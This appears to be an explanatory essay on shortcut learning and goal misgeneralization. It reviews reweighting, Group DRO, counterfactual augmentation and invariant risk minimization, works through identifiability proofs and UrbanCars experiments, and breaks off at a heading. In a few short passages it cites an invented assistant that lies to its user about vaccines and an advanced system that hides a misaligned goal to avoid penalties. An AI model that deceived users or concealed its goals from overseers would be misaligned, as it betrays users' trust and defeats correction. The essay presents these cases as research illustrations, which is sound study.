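# Why remedies that must name a shortcut in advance may not prevent unforeseen learned goals

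## The remedies, and the objection to them

A machine-learning model can learn to use anything that helps it fit its training examples, including features its designers never meant it to use. The usual example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can classify nearly all of them correctly from the background. Such a model may well classify a gull on a lawn as a landbird.

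The bird's own appearance is the *core feature*, the one the designers want the model to rely on. The background is a *proxy*, a feature that accompanies the core feature in training but may not do so later. A proxy that a model relies on to predict or act is a *shortcut*. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates proxies that come from the world (waterbirds do live near water) from proxies that come from how people gathered the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. The survey also notes that which features are wrong depends on the task. Someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would call the background the core feature. The images alone don't determine which feature is core, so a person has to decide.

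Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues turned the example into a test in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of the birds in the training set had the matching background. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network trained on this set reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the group where it did worst. The second figure, called *worst-group accuracy*, is the standard measure of how much a shortcut reduces accuracy.

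### From wrong features to wrong goals

Something similar can happen to a system that acts. In CoinRun, a simple platform video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agents still got past the enemies but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's score, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them.

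This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, although its training feedback was correct. "Pursues" describes only behaviour, since Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Langosco and colleagues give a probabilistic version. The agent gets low reward in the new situation, but its path is more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of undirected policies, which rules out an agent that merely gets stuck in a corner.

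The proxy was not obvious even after the failure had been observed. The CoinRun agents' behaviour fits both "run right" and "run to the tall wall that faces left". Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to distinguish the two, and these favoured "run right".

The feedback here is correct, which distinguishes this problem from a wrongly specified reward, often called *specification gaming*. If the programmers had rewarded the agent for every step to the right, it would have run right because of that reward, and a better reward would have fixed the problem. In CoinRun the reward was already right. But on levels where the coin always sits at the end, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same points, so the points cannot distinguish them. Real cases can be harder to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing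 from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues leave open whether it had learned "be informative" where its trainers meant "be informative unless that does harm", or whether the raters, whose instructions put helpfulness first, would have rewarded that answer.

### Reweighting

The first remedy changes how much each training example counts. Someone tags every example with its label $y$ and with the value $a$ of the suspected shortcut, and each example then gets the weight

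$$w(y,a)=\frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)}.$$

The denominator is how often the pair of label and shortcut occurs in the data. The numerator is how often it would occur if the two were independent. Weighted this way, the data look like a sample from a world where they are independent. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use this formula and prove that the best predictor for that world depends only on the core feature. Their proof assumes a causal model with a single shortcut, the one the tag describes.

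Suppose two classes are equally common and the background matches the label 95% of the time. Each matching pair, such as a waterbird on water, makes up 0.475 of the data, so its weight is 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53. Each mismatching pair makes up 0.025, so its weight is 0.25/0.025 = 10. Suppose also that a watermark nobody has tagged appears on 80% of the waterbird photographs and 20% of the landbird photographs, whatever the background. For 1,000 images, the totals are as follows.

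| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted count | Images with watermark | Weighted count with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 0.53 | 250 | 380 | 200 |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 10 | 250 | 20 | 200 |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 0.53 | 250 | 95 | 50 |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 10 | 250 | 5 | 50 |

The background is now useless for guessing the label, since each class has 250 weighted images on each background. The watermark is exactly as useful as before: it marks 400 out of 500 waterbirds and 100 out of 500 landbirds, with or without the weights. This holds for any watermark $m$ that is independent of the background given the label, because

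$$\sum_a w(y,a)\,P(y,a)\,P(m\mid y)=P(y)\,P(m\mid y)\sum_a P(a)=P(y,m).$$

The independence matters because correcting for a named shortcut can also remove unnamed ones that depend on it. Suppose the watermark depended only on the background, because one photographer works at lakes and watermarks every photo. Reweighting by background would then also remove the watermark's correlation with the label, even though nobody had named the watermark. The problem is proxies that correlate with the label independently of the named shortcut.

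A simpler scheme weights each group by the inverse of its frequency. In the balanced example above, these weights differ from the formula's only by a constant factor. Like the formula, this scheme requires the designers to specify the groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) notes that they must do this at training time, though not at test time.

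### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, starts from the same tags. Each pair of label and shortcut value forms a group $g$, and the pair is the example's *group label*. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group DRO looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss $\ell$ on whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

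The algorithm keeps a running weight for every group and raises it while that group's loss is high. Large networks can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group, so Sagawa and colleagues got good results only when they stopped training early or penalised large parameters heavily. With those settings tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy on the bird images was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for Group DRO. Naming the shortcut correctly usually helps a lot, but it does not guarantee an improvement. On a language task where negation words were the shortcut, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

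Sagawa and colleagues' method requires naming the shortcut in advance, because they use prior knowledge of it to divide the training examples into groups. They also assume that every training example has a group label, which a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, calls a strong assumption. The name does not have to be exact, though. In a task where the model had to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender tag and supplied "wearing lipstick" instead, along with four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true tag and 37.8% with ordinary training. Lipstick correlates with gender, much as the lakeside watermark correlates with water, and this was enough to produce most of the improvement.

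### Counterfactual augmentation

Another remedy adds edited copies of the training examples, and it comes in two forms that ask for different knowledge.

One form changes the shortcut and keeps the label. In images, researchers can paste the same duck onto a meadow and still label it a waterbird. In text, they have swapped gendered words, so that a sentence about a doctor who is late appears once with "he" and once with "she". Whoever makes the edit has to specify what to change, so the shortcut must be named in advance. The most recent methods keep this requirement. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, avoid retraining by using a helper model to rewrite each incoming text once for every value of the shortcut, then averaging the main model's predictions over the rewrites. If the task is to guess an occupation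 from a biography, the rewrites might differ only in names and pronouns. Matton and colleagues assume that the user knows the shortcut and all its possible values.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses how such edits affect the cues they leave unedited, using a simple linear model in which all cues are independent of one another given the label. The trained classifier gives zero weight to any cue that the edits randomise. A cue outside the *coverage* of the edits, meaning the set of shortcuts they address, gets a weight proportional to $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is how often the cue agrees with the label. For the 80% watermark that is log 4, or about 1.39, whether or not the edits address the background. In this model, the classifier can keep these weights and still get every group right if the core feature outweighs all the uncovered cues together.

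The other form changes the core feature and flips the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and positive as negative, with no unnecessary changes. One network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals but only 55.7% on the rewritten ones. After training on both sets, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewritten ones. Nobody had to list the proxies, because anything the editors left alone, such as the film's genre, now appears under both labels and stops predicting either.

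Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) build on this advantage in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and tend to overrate long or neatly formatted ones. They object that many existing fixes target only factors specified beforehand. In their method, a language model lists the qualities that ought to matter, such as factuality, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on each. Because a clearer answer may also be longer, they add pairs in which neither answer addresses the question and label each pair a tie. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%.

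So some of these remedies require people to name the core feature instead of the shortcut. They also require an editor who can change that feature and little else, which editors do not always manage.

### The objection

Suppose now that a proxy exists and nobody has thought of it. The objection runs as follows.

1. Reweighting, Group DRO and edits to a shortcut act on the features that someone has named, and on other features only so far as those go along with the named ones.
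2. Training for a complex task contains many proxies for the intended goal, and the designers will not think of all of them.
3. Where a proxy and the intended goal earn the same feedback throughout training, the feedback cannot determine which of them the system learns. That depends on *inductive bias*, meaning whatever in the model or training method makes it prefer one solution among those that fit the data equally well.
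4. A capable system that has learned the proxy will go on pursuing it competently after it comes apart from the intended goal.

Even if developers apply these remedies flawlessly, a capable system may still have learned a goal based on a proxy nobody thought of.

The claim about how remedies act follows almost by arithmetic, as the watermark example shows, so most of the dispute is about the other steps. To argue that proxies are abundant, Langosco and colleagues offer an analogy with evolution, which selects for having descendants but produced people who care about food and love. These are easier to pursue than reproductive success and bring more frequent rewards along the way. Proxies in machine learning can have the same two advantages, which gives some reason to expect systems to learn them. But Langosco and colleagues call the existence of a proxy necessary, not sufficient, for goal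 misgeneralization.

Varying the training data works well when designers already know the proxy. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels helps a lot. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data, but they say the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. People regularly fail to do this even for image classifiers, a far simpler case than an assistant acting in the world.

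The hardest proxies to anticipate may be conditions that never varied during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to run Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same behavior. When the pandemic arrives and Alice asks for a video call, an assistant with the first goal tries to talk her into going to a restaurant, and in their invented dialogue it lies to her about vaccines to persuade her. The absence of a pandemic was constant throughout its training, as were the absence of a major world war, cheap clean water in rich countries, and the fact that quantum computers had not replaced ordinary ones. Nobody lists such conditions as suspected shortcuts, because nothing in the data would make anyone suspect them.

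Naming a condition would not be enough if it never varied in the training data. If $a$ takes the same value in every example, then $P(a)=1$ and $P(y,a)=P(y)$, so the weight $w(y,a)$ is always 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Group DRO has no examples of the missing group to learn from. The original CoinRun levels had this problem because the coin's position never changed. Someone has to think of the condition and also produce data in which it varies.

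Edits to the core feature need no list of proxies, but they carry over less easily to goals than to labels. A classifier that relies on genre gets a flipped film review wrong, and training corrects it. The equivalent edit in CoinRun would take out the coin and offer no points. Every route through that level earns zero, so the agent loses no reward by running to the right, and training does not correct it. To correct the agent, someone must build a *distinguishing case*, a situation where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, that means a level with the coin somewhere else.

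The weakness of this conclusion is that it shows only what remains possible, not how likely it is. Shah and colleagues concede that they built many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are poor evidence of how often it happens unprompted. They suggest measuring what fraction of fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when they change. Until more is known about inductive bias, a critic can accept every premise and still expect most systems to learn roughly the intended goal. The possibility still matters because a bad case could do serious harm. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, describes two advanced systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intend, while the other has a different goal and is smart enough to know that open misbehaviour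 will bring a penalty.

### Three degrees of not naming

Researchers often say that a method works without knowledge of the shortcut. This can mean any of three things, and what a good result shows depends on which one they mean.

The mildest remedy is to do without group labels in the training set. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) computes weights that roughly balance the groups without these labels, which saves a lot of labour. But such a method may still use group labels in a smaller validation set to choose the settings that protect the worst group. Alavi points out that several well-known methods deal with known shortcuts and need group labels for either training or validation. When the labels are used only for validation, someone has still named the shortcut, but has labelled fewer examples.

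A stricter condition also rules out group labels in validation. Alavi's method meets this condition and proposes edits based on the model's mistakes. In its strongest results, though, it chose from a library of edits that matched the benchmarks' shortcuts, so the right concept was already listed even though no image was tagged with it. When the method had to generate its edits from scratch, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits.

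The objection concerns the strictest condition, under which nobody has the concept at all. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) assumes this condition. A model may have learned several wrong cues of any complexity, and no labels for them exist because nobody knows them beforehand. The paper's method is to alter an image until the classifier changes its answer, then look at what had to change. This can reveal a cue nobody had listed, provided that the classifier's answer depends on something an edit can change and that someone who sees the cue recognises it as wrong. Alice's assistant would be a poor candidate for such a search before the pandemic, when all its bookings were the ones she wanted.

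## Proofs about what training data alone can reveal

A training method can look for shortcuts in the data even when nobody has named one. Datasets usually pool examples from several sources, such as different countries, cameras or years, which researchers call *environments*. The most promising clue to a shortcut is that its relation to the label changes between environments. A heron looks the same in every country, but the share of waterbirds photographed on water might be 95% in one country and 80% in another. A method that kept only the features with an unchanging relation to the label would therefore discard the background.

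Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no method can identify the stable features from the pooled examples alone without further assumptions. They define the stable features as the direct causes of the label, because the label depends on these in the same way whatever else changes. Designers choose the core feature but not which features are stable, though in the examples below the core feature is the stable one.

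### One dataset, two explanations

Lin and colleagues' example has two binary features, which can be pictured as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Half the images are labelled 0 and half are labelled 1. In the pooled data, both features match the label in 63.75% of images, only the shape matches in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. So the shape matches the label in 75% of images and the colour in 85%.

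If shape is the stable feature, the label follows the shape 75% of the time in every environment, while the colour matches the label in 80% of images in environment A and 90% in environment B. If colour is the stable feature instead, the label follows the colour 85% of the time in every environment, while the shape matches the label in 80% of images in A and 70% in B.

The two environments are equally large. For a given label, whether the shape matches is independent of whether the colour does, so multiplying the two probabilities gives the frequency of each pattern. For instance, if shape is stable, both features match in 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 of the images in A.

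| Features that match the label | Shape stable: A | Shape stable: B | Shape stable: average | Colour stable: A | Colour stable: B | Colour stable: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

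The averages are identical, so the pooled data fit both explanations perfectly and more data of the same kind would not favour either.

The difference appears in a new environment where the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time. A model that relies on colour scores 85% there if colour is the stable feature and 10% if shape is the stable feature. Ordinary training tends to produce such a model, because colour is right almost twice as often as shape when the two conflict.

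### The theorem

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to any such dataset. Let $X_v$ be the stable features, $X_s$ the unstable ones and $Y$ the label, with $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$. Then there are other features $X'_v$ and $X'_s$, stable and unstable respectively, such that

$$X'_v\neq X_v,\qquad X'_v\cap X_s\neq\varnothing,$$

and $X'_v$ and $X'_s$, together with some random noise, generate exactly the same distribution $P(X,Y)$. In words, for every explanation of the pooled data there is a rival that fits equally well and counts at least one of the unstable features as stable.

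The proof swaps the roles of the features. With one feature of each kind, it rests on the identity

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)=P(X_v,X_s,Y).$$

The left-hand side, read from left to right, describes a procedure that generates the data by drawing the unstable feature, then a label that depends on it, then the other feature given the first two. A uniform random number is enough to make each draw with the right probabilities, so this procedure always exists, and in it the unstable feature causes the label. If there are several stable features, swapping just one is enough.

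The theorem does not require the rival explanation to be plausible. For the digits, both explanations are equally simple, but for the bird photographs, the rival might be that standing in front of a lake gives an animal webbed feet. A person would reject that at once, using knowledge that is not in the dataset. The theorem rules out only methods that have no such knowledge and make no assumption in its place. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that, without assumptions about how the data arose, no algorithm can generalise well across all possible changes of environment.

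### The experiment on digits

Keeping the environments separate changes the problem, since columns A and B in the table differ. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced a method that uses such differences. They point out that researchers habitually shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys the information about which features are stable.

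Their method, IRM, looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once. The practical version trains a model $\Phi$ to minimise

$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The number $w$ only multiplies the model's output. Its gradient measures whether making the model more or less confident would reduce the loss in that environment.

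In the case where shape is stable, a model that learned colour from the pooled data is 85% confident in each answer. That is too confident for A, where colour is right 80% of the time, and not confident enough for B, where it is right 90% of the time. With the usual logistic loss, the gradients are about +0.087 in A and −0.087 in B. They cancel out in the pooled data, so ordinary training leaves the model unchanged. IRM squares each gradient before adding them, so both increase the penalty. A model that relies on shape with 75% confidence has a gradient of zero in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

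*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, a method meant to work without environment labels. EIIL first trains an ordinary model as a reference. It then divides the training examples into two invented environments in the way that makes the reference model look as unstable as possible by IRM's measure. Finally, it runs IRM, or another method that needs environments, on that division. If the reference model relies entirely on a shortcut, this division puts the examples where the shortcut matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other.

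This can work well. On the waterbird photographs, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, although no one had specified backgrounds as the shortcut. Group DRO, which used real group labels, reached 84.6%.

Lin and colleagues then tested both methods on two sets of coloured digits, one for each explanation. In the test images, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. They also tested Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong.

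| Method | Has environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL did well when shape was stable because its reference model had learned colour, the wrong feature. When colour was stable, the reference model again learned colour, which was now the right feature. EIIL divided the images in a way that made colour look unstable, and its final model relied on shape. Its score of 17.8% is far below the 80.1% that ordinary training achieved. IRM did well in both cases, and its only extra information was which environment each image came from.

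### Environments in which the proxy varies

Environment labels do not name a proxy. In the digit experiment, the labels given to IRM did not mark either colour or shape as suspect. This is an advantage over reweighting and Group DRO, and it means that some remedies for shortcuts do not require anyone to think of the shortcut.

Methods like IRM depend on the proxy's relationship to the label varying between environments. Suppose the bird photographs come from two countries, and the unnoticed watermark predicts the label equally well in both. IRM will keep the watermark because, by its measure, the watermark is as stable as the bird's beak. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, that no amount of data can identify the stable features if the unstable ones relate to the label in the same way in every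 environment. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) works out exactly which sets of features pass a test for stability across environments. If the environments vary enough, these are the sets that contain every direct cause of the label and none of its effects. The test excludes an effect, such as a colour someone adds to match the label, if some environment changes a mechanism on the path from the label to that effect. Designers might meet this condition by luck for a proxy they have never thought of, but to check that they have met it for every proxy, they would need a list of the proxies, which they lack.

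Recent experiments with text show both the strength of IRM and this dependence. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted three kinds of shortcut in three text datasets and reversed them at test time. IRM beat ordinary training on the reversed data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data where the shortcut still held. When the shortcut was equally strong in both training environments, there was no difference for IRM to use, and it became equivalent to ordinary training.

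Grunenwald and colleagues also used real biographies, in which gender correlates with profession. IRM raised average accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78% when the correlation was reversed. But they knew the shortcut and made it vary between environments, by sampling the biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one and 80% in the other. They also cite earlier work on language inference, which found little benefit when the environments were existing genres of text, and more when researchers built them around a known bias. So the good results with IRM are weaker evidence about unforeseen proxies than they look.

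IRM can also fail for other reasons. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version can fail even with environment labels, most clearly on digits where colour was the stable feature. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), ordinary training reached 27.2% accuracy on another version of the coloured digits, and IRM did worse because it enforced a kind of stability that did not fit how the data arose. The paper's own method, which chooses the kind of stability from the data, reached 45.2%, a large improvement but still below the roughly 50% expected from guessing at random between two classes.

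Even when the environments vary enough, finding the stable features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data but no efficient algorithm can, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, and Zhou and colleagues also describe several common structures in which efficient methods work.

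### Side information

Many datasets have no environment labels but do record when or where each example was collected. Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, uses such a side variable $Z$. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns examples to environments, looking for the assignment that makes the current model appear most unstable, and trains the model to remain stable under it. The method identifies the stable features if two conditions hold, along with some more technical assumptions:

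$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho,$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\geq C>0\quad\text{for each unstable feature }X_s^k\text{ and some }\rho.$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known. The top condition requires that the side variable give no information about the label beyond what the stable features give. The bottom condition requires that, for each unstable feature, some way of splitting the data by the side variable change how that feature relates to the label. Lin and colleagues also prove that their method fails if either condition does not hold.

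The problem with inventing environments from the inputs and labels themselves, as EIIL does, is that this can violate the top condition. In an extreme case, one environment would contain all the waterbirds and the other all the landbirds. The environment would then reveal the label, and even the bird's appearance would seem to be an unstable predictor. A time stamp or a map location usually doesn't carry this risk.

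In a simulation where the proxy weakened over time, ZIN reached 85.4% in the worst test environment using only the time of each example. IRM with the true environments reached 85.5%, ordinary training 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

A test on photographs of faces comes closer to the situation in the objection. The task was to detect smiling, and the shortcut was gender. Lin and colleagues withheld the gender tag from ZIN and supplied other attributes, such as blond hair, eyeglasses and high cheekbones. With one attribute, the lowest accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. It was 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. Supplying many attributes makes it more likely that at least one correlates with a shortcut nobody has listed.

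However, adding variables indiscriminately can backfire. In classifying land cover from satellite data, location raised accuracy in a new region from 58.3% to 66.1%, but climate raised it only to 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the fact that climate itself helps predict land cover, which breaks the top condition.

The last condition is harder to establish because it covers every unstable feature, including those nobody knows about. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) object in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* that these requirements cannot be verified without more assumptions. Side information can still be useful, but a designer who uses it successfully may be unable to tell whether it covered every unstable feature.

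### Assumptions that suit the task

A method can also get around the theorem by favouring one explanation over others. EIIL does this by treating whatever the reference model learned as suspect. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires either knowing the shortcut or having a reference model that relies on it.

Creager and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the noise in the digit labels while keeping shape stable. With more than 20% noise, colour was the better cue in training, the reference model learned it, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10% noise, shape was the better cue and the reference model learned that instead, so ordinary training did well and EIIL failed. When they named the shortcut in advance, by hand-writing a reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

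Chen and colleagues, who work on graphs such as molecular structures, propose assumptions that look weaker. One is that every unstable feature changes its relation to the label between environments. The other is that the unstable feature predicts the label either better than the stable feature in every environment or worse in every environment. They say these assumptions resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

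This does not seem to hold for the numbers above. If shape is stable at 75%, colour predicts better in both environments, at 80% and 90%. If colour is stable at 85%, shape predicts worse in both, at 80% and 70%. Both explanations satisfy both assumptions and produce the same pooled data. In practice, Chen and colleagues' method also relies on an assistant model to tell them apart, and that model has to be sensitive to the unstable feature. Relying on that sensitivity may be a reasonable bet for molecules, and they report improvements of up to 30% on some of their datasets. But it is the same sort of bet as EIIL's, and someone has to know the task well enough to make it.

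Work from 2026 still needs such a bet. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026), which infers hidden environments for recommender systems, notes that observations alone do not identify hidden variables, so it adds its own constraints.

### Interventions

The theorem applies to data that someone has only observed. A single experiment that changes one feature can distinguish two explanations that no amount of pooled observational data could. Suppose an experimenter colours new digits by tossing a coin, before the process that produces the labels has run. Colour and label will still match 85% of the time if colour causes the label, but only 50% of the time if the label depends on shape.

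The experimenter had to choose colour, but an experiment can change many things at once without anyone knowing which of them matters. For example, moving every object in the video game CoinRun to a random place would also move the coin.

An agent that collects its own data by acting still has this problem, because its actions can only vary what the training environment lets it vary. For example, nothing a CoinRun agent does will move the coin. Someone else has to supply levels with the coin in other places, either by hand, at random, or by searching for levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that it gets much less reward than the best possible policy would.

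### How far the theorem supports the objection

The theorem supports the objection's claim that training feedback may fail to determine what a system learns. In one respect it goes further than that claim requires, because shape and colour give different answers in 32.5% of the pooled images. Even these images do not settle which feature to rely on, since the labels are noisy and each feature is sometimes wrong.

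The match with goal misgeneralization is looser. CoinRun's rewards contain no noise, and the only difficulty is that the original levels include no case that distinguishes the intended goal from the learned one. The noisy version is probably a better model of systems that learn from human ratings, since raters make mistakes and disagree.

The theorem also concerns a single dataset alone. A model already trained on much other material may have learned something about which features tend to be stable, much as a person knows that lakes do not cause webbed feet. This would be side information or a helpful inductive bias, both of which the theorem allows for. But the bias may be wrong for a proxy that was just as stable in the earlier material.

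The main limitation is that the result concerns the worst case. It shows that a rival explanation exists for every dataset, but it does not estimate how often the rival is true or how often a real model learns the wrong feature. Ordinary training scored 80.1% on the digits where colour was stable, because the most predictive feature happened to be the stable one. The same training scored 14.5% on the digits where shape was stable. Unforeseen proxies will cause trouble often if most tasks are like the second case, but only occasionally if most are like the first.

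## Experiments in which only some shortcuts are named

Reweighting bird photographs by background leaves an unrelated watermark exactly as predictive of the label as before. Treating one shortcut can still make a model do worse on others. Researchers have tested this by building datasets with several known shortcuts and naming only some of them for the training method. This often lowers accuracy, sometimes sharply, on images where an unnamed shortcut points to the wrong answer.

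### Two planted shortcuts and a real one

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which each image shows a car in front of a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and the object also matches in 95% (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck). For a given type of car, the background and object vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of 8,000.

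An ordinary network was 97.6% accurate on images with the same mix as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points when only the object was misleading, and by 69.2 points when both were. Li and colleagues report the three drops separately because worst-group accuracy would mainly reflect the images where both cues mislead.

They then gave several methods the group labels for one shortcut and withheld the labels for the other. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the training mix. SUBG resamples the training images to balance the groups.

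| Method | Named shortcut | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| SUBG | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| SUBG | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

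Naming one shortcut nearly removed that shortcut's effect but made the accuracy drop from the unnamed one two to four times as large. In the worst case, SUBG with object labels, accuracy on images with a misleading background fell from about 82% to 33%. Two other methods that use group labels also widened the gap for the unnamed shortcut, regardless of which of the two was named. Yet all four methods did better than ordinary training on images where both cues mislead. Whether naming a single shortcut helps therefore depends on which images the system will be used on.

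Methods that guess the groups have the same trouble. EIIL's choice of shortcut depends on its reference model, and on UrbanCars, training that model for one extra pass through the data was enough to change which shortcut EIIL treated and which it made worse. After one pass, an ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. With the one-pass network as its reference, EIIL cut the accuracy drop for misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points and raised the drop for misleading objects to 24.7. With the two-pass network, the drops were 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects.

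Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that no experimenter had planted. Researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for more than a decade. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact there, but none of its validation photographs of cartons do. ResNet-50, a standard image network, recognised only 48% of the cartons in the validation set, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation photograph, the network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

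Every model was affected, though larger ones less so. The average fall across all the models tested was 10.7 points. Even CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, recognised 12 to 16 percentage points more of the cartons once they carried a watermark. One of the web collections used to train it also contains watermarked cartons. This is good evidence for the objection's claim that designers will not think of every proxy, because it comes from one of the most heavily studied datasets in the field.

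The evidence that treating one shortcut worsens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Adding the watermark raised an ordinary network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. The increase was 36 points for networks trained on images with either altered textures or altered backgrounds. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs.

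Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of image edit, such as swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. Another classifier predicts which kind of change a new image shows and gives more weight to the matching layer. On UrbanCars, the three accuracy drops shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no group labels, but someone must specify the types of shortcut in advance. They accepted this restriction partly because earlier theoretical work had shown that unknown shortcuts cannot be removed without some inductive bias.

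### How treating one shortcut can hurt

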